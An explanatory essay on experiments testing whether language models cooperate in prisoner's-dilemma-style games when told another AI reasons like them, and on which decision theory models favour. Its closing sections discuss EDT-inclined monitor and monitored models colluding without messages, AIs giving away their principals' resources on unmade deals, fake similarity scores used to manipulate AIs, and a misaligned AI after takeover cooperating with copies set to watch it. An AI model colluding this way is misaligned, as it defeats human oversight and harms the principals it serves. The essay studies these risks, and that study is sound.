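Some language models will cooperate with another AI if they are told that it reasons much as they do. Akash Kundu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026). They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They told each model to maximise its own points. They also gave it a percentage score for how similarly the two players reasoned, and told it that the other player could see the score too. They collected ten decisions from each model at every score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

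| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defected at 0%, and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Defected at every score |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to never cooperating |
| **GPT-4o (an older model)** | Chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more at high scores |

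When the prompt left out similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The models that cooperated seem to have done so for selfish reasons. A separate language model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising their own points was important in the models' reasoning at every score, while concern for the players' combined points was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96% of answers used the superrational argument that players who reason alike will probably decide alike.

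The defectors also noticed the similarity, but used it differently. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that the other player would see this too, so both would defect. That prediction is correct for two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, but the model made it after settling on defection. It did not consider what the other player would do if GPT-5.4 mini itself cooperated, which EDT requires. Claude Haiku sometimes gave the same argument. This may be why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, since the more alike the players are, the surer each can be that the other will also find the argument for defecting.

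### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues describe the cooperators' reasoning with what they call a similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. That player assumes the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and stay put with probability 1 − *b*. The strategy is stable if no switch looks profitable on that assumption. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, the standard idea in game theory, in which a player has nothing to gain by switching while the other stays put.

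If *b* = 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection isn't stable, because each player gets 1 but would expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 from switching to cooperation. Mutual cooperation is stable, because each player gets 2 and would expect only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 from switching to defection. If *b* = 0.4, switching to cooperation gives 0.8 and switching to defection gives 2.2, so only mutual defection is stable. The dividing line is *b* = 0.5. When *b* is 0, the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, under it, exact copies play whichever shared strategy is best for them.

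The probability *b* plays the same role as the link between Alice's two AIs, although the 40/60 deal needed a stronger link than this game does. CDT ignores such links, so the researchers offer the similarity equilibrium as a description of how some models behave, without claiming that an ideal agent should choose this way.

It describes the models' behavior quite well. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2, with the temptation to defect raised to match, the dividing line between defecting and cooperating should have dropped to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as expected. Gemini's switch from defecting to cooperating also became sharper when it had more time to reason.

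However, a score of "60% similar" could also mean a 60% chance that both players make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so EDT recommends defecting, and the threshold for cooperating rises to 75%. In one answer, Claude Haiku used this reading at a score of 80% and cooperated because cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. The researchers had already rewritten their prompt because models' interpretations of an earlier version ranged from correlated answers to shared values. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from different readings of the score and have little to do with decision theory.

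Five of the models also played four other games. In one, three players could each put a point into a pot, which grew by half before being divided equally among them. The dividing line is again 50%, yet DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time at any score, and Claude Haiku never did. Only Gemini contributed regularly at scores of 60% and above. Results were also mixed in a pricing game where two sellers can undercut each other. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is already worthwhile if you expect the other player to cooperate, the scores mattered when they were low, because low scores discouraged some models from cooperating.

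The oddest result came from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Most scores made the models more likely to swerve, but at a score of 0% Gemma always drove straight on. Its reasoning was that a completely different player would do the opposite, so there was no danger of a crash. Two copies of Gemma that both acted on a false score of 0% would collide.

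### A score based on coin tosses

The source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told them that it was based on one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and the prisoner's dilemma itself. In two of the ten, the "answers" being compared were coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either player. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score came from these. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Similarly, people tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

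Small changes in wording could matter more than the basis of the score. Claude Haiku's strange peak in cooperation at 80% disappeared when the prompt named a test, and its cooperation then rose steadily with the score. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, Haiku always defected.

The researchers then measured how similar five of the models really were. On most tests, pairs of models gave the same answer between 62% and 99% of the time, though they agreed much less on a very hard exam. Models that read each other's answers and reasoning also tended to judge themselves highly similar, even on the exam. When the models played with these measured scores, their average payoff was 1.02 with scores based on agreement in the exam, barely better than the 1 point for mutual defection, and 1.73 with scores based on moral dilemmas.

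These averages don't show that GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so a partner that cooperates because the two agree about moral dilemmas gets nothing. Two systems can answer hundreds of questions alike and still differ on whether to cooperate. A study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which Kundu and colleagues cite, is more encouraging. They told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation tracked whether the models expected to share reasoning, not merely whether they were the same model. Evidence of shared reasoning is closer to what an EDT agent should want than agreement about moral dilemmas.

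Actual similarity also seems to matter, even without a similarity score. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of models play eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less that was new.

### Which theory do the models favour?

Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to do this. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the set's 537 multiple-choice questions have a correct answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask for the model's own view of what an agent should do.

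Models that understand these problems better also tend to give the answers that EDT favours. Oesterheld and colleagues found this first, and Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeats the result, and adds that giving a model more computing time raises both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

Most of the questions only separate CDT from the other theories, so an "EDT answer" may equally be an FDT answer. Anthropic looked at 102 cases in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12 it thought they disagreed, and it sided with FDT ten times. One of these was a version of XOR blackmail, where it refused to pay. But it also recognised the problem from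 Yudkowsky and Soares' paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted that this was the expected answer, so its refusal doesn't show what it would do if it actually faced the choice.

Models can answer differently in less familiar versions of a problem. The informal post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that leading models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion, as FDT recommends. But Emery Cooper, who helped write the question set, found that Opus 4.7 wrongly chose the equivalent of not smoking in a question with the same structure as the smoking lesion.

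Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Only two of them distinguish an EDT agent that updates from an updateless one. Alice's problem depends on that distinction, and two questions are too few to show which kind of agent a model is.

### How a learning system could treat its own choice as evidence

A system can reason this way without having EDT written into it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how the reasoning can arise from prediction. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, models the world as separate from itself. It predicts how the world will respond to each action, but doesn't treat the action itself as something to predict. An embedded agent considers whole universes, including itself. It is unsure which universe it is in, so it is also unsure what it will do, and it learns about its own behaviour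 in the same way as it learns about anyone else's.

Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma described above. It assigns 60% probability to universes where the other player runs the same program and so makes the same choice, and 40% to universes where the other player is unrelated and cooperates half the time. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and it expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. If it defects, that probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 points. So it cooperates, based only on its best guess about what kind of universe it is in.

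An agent that favours simple explanations would expect some similarity between agents from the start. A universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives the first a higher prior probability. The framework also guarantees that if the true universe is among those the agents consider, their play will settle into a pattern where each does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs. Those beliefs could still be wrong about acts the agent never tries.

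The same research group reports that real systems can behave like this. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The agents inferred how similar they were to the others from full records of how the others had played, without being given a similarity score.

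Training on rewards can push a model the other way. In the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than average. If 15 attempts cooperate and one defects, the defector scores 2 and each cooperator about 0.87, so training makes defection more likely. Repeating this drives the group towards defecting and scoring 0, although all would score 1 by cooperating. The method rewards an attempt for doing better against partners whose choices are already fixed, which is how CDT evaluates an act.

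The training also changed what Kimi said about theory. It became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. It said that cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational in 18 of 20 trials, up from none. On the attitude questions by Oesterheld and colleagues, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies train their products in exactly this way, and say that later training might easily undo the effect. Still, the experiment shows that a developer could change a model's decision theory without meaning to.

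### The counterpart is missing

In all five games in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the other player is real, rather than someone who exists only if a coin lands a certain way, and its choice always affects the score. A model can therefore cooperate while taking account of everything it knows. The six models that cooperated fully, including Kimi K2.6, might all still keep the whole universe after Alice's coin landed heads, as an EDT agent would.

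The games also provide little evidence about cooperation between systems with different goals. Each player plays for its own points, so their interests differ, but their positions are interchangeable and a model can easily work out that the other player faces the same problem. Alice's AIs would have to recognise that pursuing human values and making paperclips pose matching problems, even though only one of these goals has diminishing returns.

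In a closer test, researchers would give two copies of a model different tasks, toss a coin to decide which copy runs, and announce the result. The copy that runs would then choose whether to spend part of its budget on the other's task. If it shared, the researchers would need to check whether it was just being generous, by telling it in some trials that the other copy would have kept everything. They would also have to disguise the set-up, since a model trained on texts about counterfactual mugging may simply give the expected answer.

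### Whose gains count?

AI systems increasingly act for different people, some of whom are in conflict. Suppose two companies each have an AI handling a dispute, and both companies will lose more if both AIs hold out than if they settle. If the AIs know that they reason alike, each may make a reasonable concession because it expects the other to do the same, without any messages or threats. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate better with each other in this way, and might also be easier for other agents to cooperate with. Two CDT agents that cannot make a binding agreement would both hold out.

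The company that concedes needs good evidence that the other side's AI will concede too. An AI that trusts a score based on coin tosses will give away its principal's money to anyone who presents a high score, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate AIs with made-up scores. Their experiments suggest that some of the tested models aren't ready for such decisions. It would help to check that the score measures the right thing and that the other AI's choice varies with one's own.

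A reliable measure of similarity could even give CDT followers a reason to build cooperative AIs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two people each choose a threshold between 0 and 1 for their AI. Each AI observes the difference between the thresholds plus random noise of up to 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If both people choose 1, both AIs always cooperate. If one person lowers the threshold to 0.9, that person's AI defects 20% of the time, but the difference in thresholds also makes the other AI defect 10% of the time. With the payoffs in the paper's example, this leaves the person who lowered the threshold worse off. CDT takes this effect into account because each person's choice causally changes what the other AI observes.

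Cooperation between AIs can also be bad for everyone else. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, the two prisoners do best as a pair if both stay silent, but the prosecutor loses. People may also want two AIs *not* to cooperate, for example when one is supposed to check the other's work. Anthropic points out that EDT-inclined models might be harder to use to monitor themselves. If a monitor and the system it watches can each work out that both would do better by overlooking the other's faults, they can collude without communicating, so inspecting their messages wouldn't reveal it. Kundu and colleagues also worry about similar agents colluding against users, and about many of them making the same mistake at once, for instance in financial markets.

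Using a less similar model as the monitor should make such collusion harder, although models from several companies were willing to cooperate once they saw a high score. Training models to follow CDT would remove this route to collusion, but also the benefits of such cooperation in disputes. CDT agents can still collude if they meet repeatedly or can make binding agreements.

Counterfactual cooperation raises a further problem because the AI's principal gives something up and can't get anything in return. Suppose two research groups enter a lottery for a year's use of a supercomputer. Each would prefer a guaranteed half of the time to the lottery, because the second half would be worth less to it than the first. One group wins, and its AI gives half the time to the loser because the loser's AI would have done the same if it had won. Both groups might have approved of this before the draw,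 but the winner has now lost half its prize to another group's research.

These groups can agree before the draw, which Alice's AIs could not do. They can sign a contract, or tell their AIs to share and let each other check the instructions. Either would be more reliable than hoping that two AIs independently think of the same deal. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes a project that compares ways of helping AI agents cooperate, and enforceable contracts were among the best in its tests. For most work that AIs do for people, letting them honour deals that nobody made seems to bring little benefit and a real risk that they will give away things their principals wanted to keep.

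The case for building AIs with a disposition to cooperate on these grounds is better where no contract is possible. If a misaligned AI took over, humans would be better off if it spared a planet because humans who succeeded at alignment would have rewarded it. But the same disposition could lead it to make deals with other misaligned AIs, or to cooperate with copies of itself that humans had set to watch it. Developers would risk weakening their own monitoring now for a chance of being spared later, and that chance depends on distant humans giving the reward. It seems wiser to build AIs that understand these arguments but ask their principals before giving anything up because of them.
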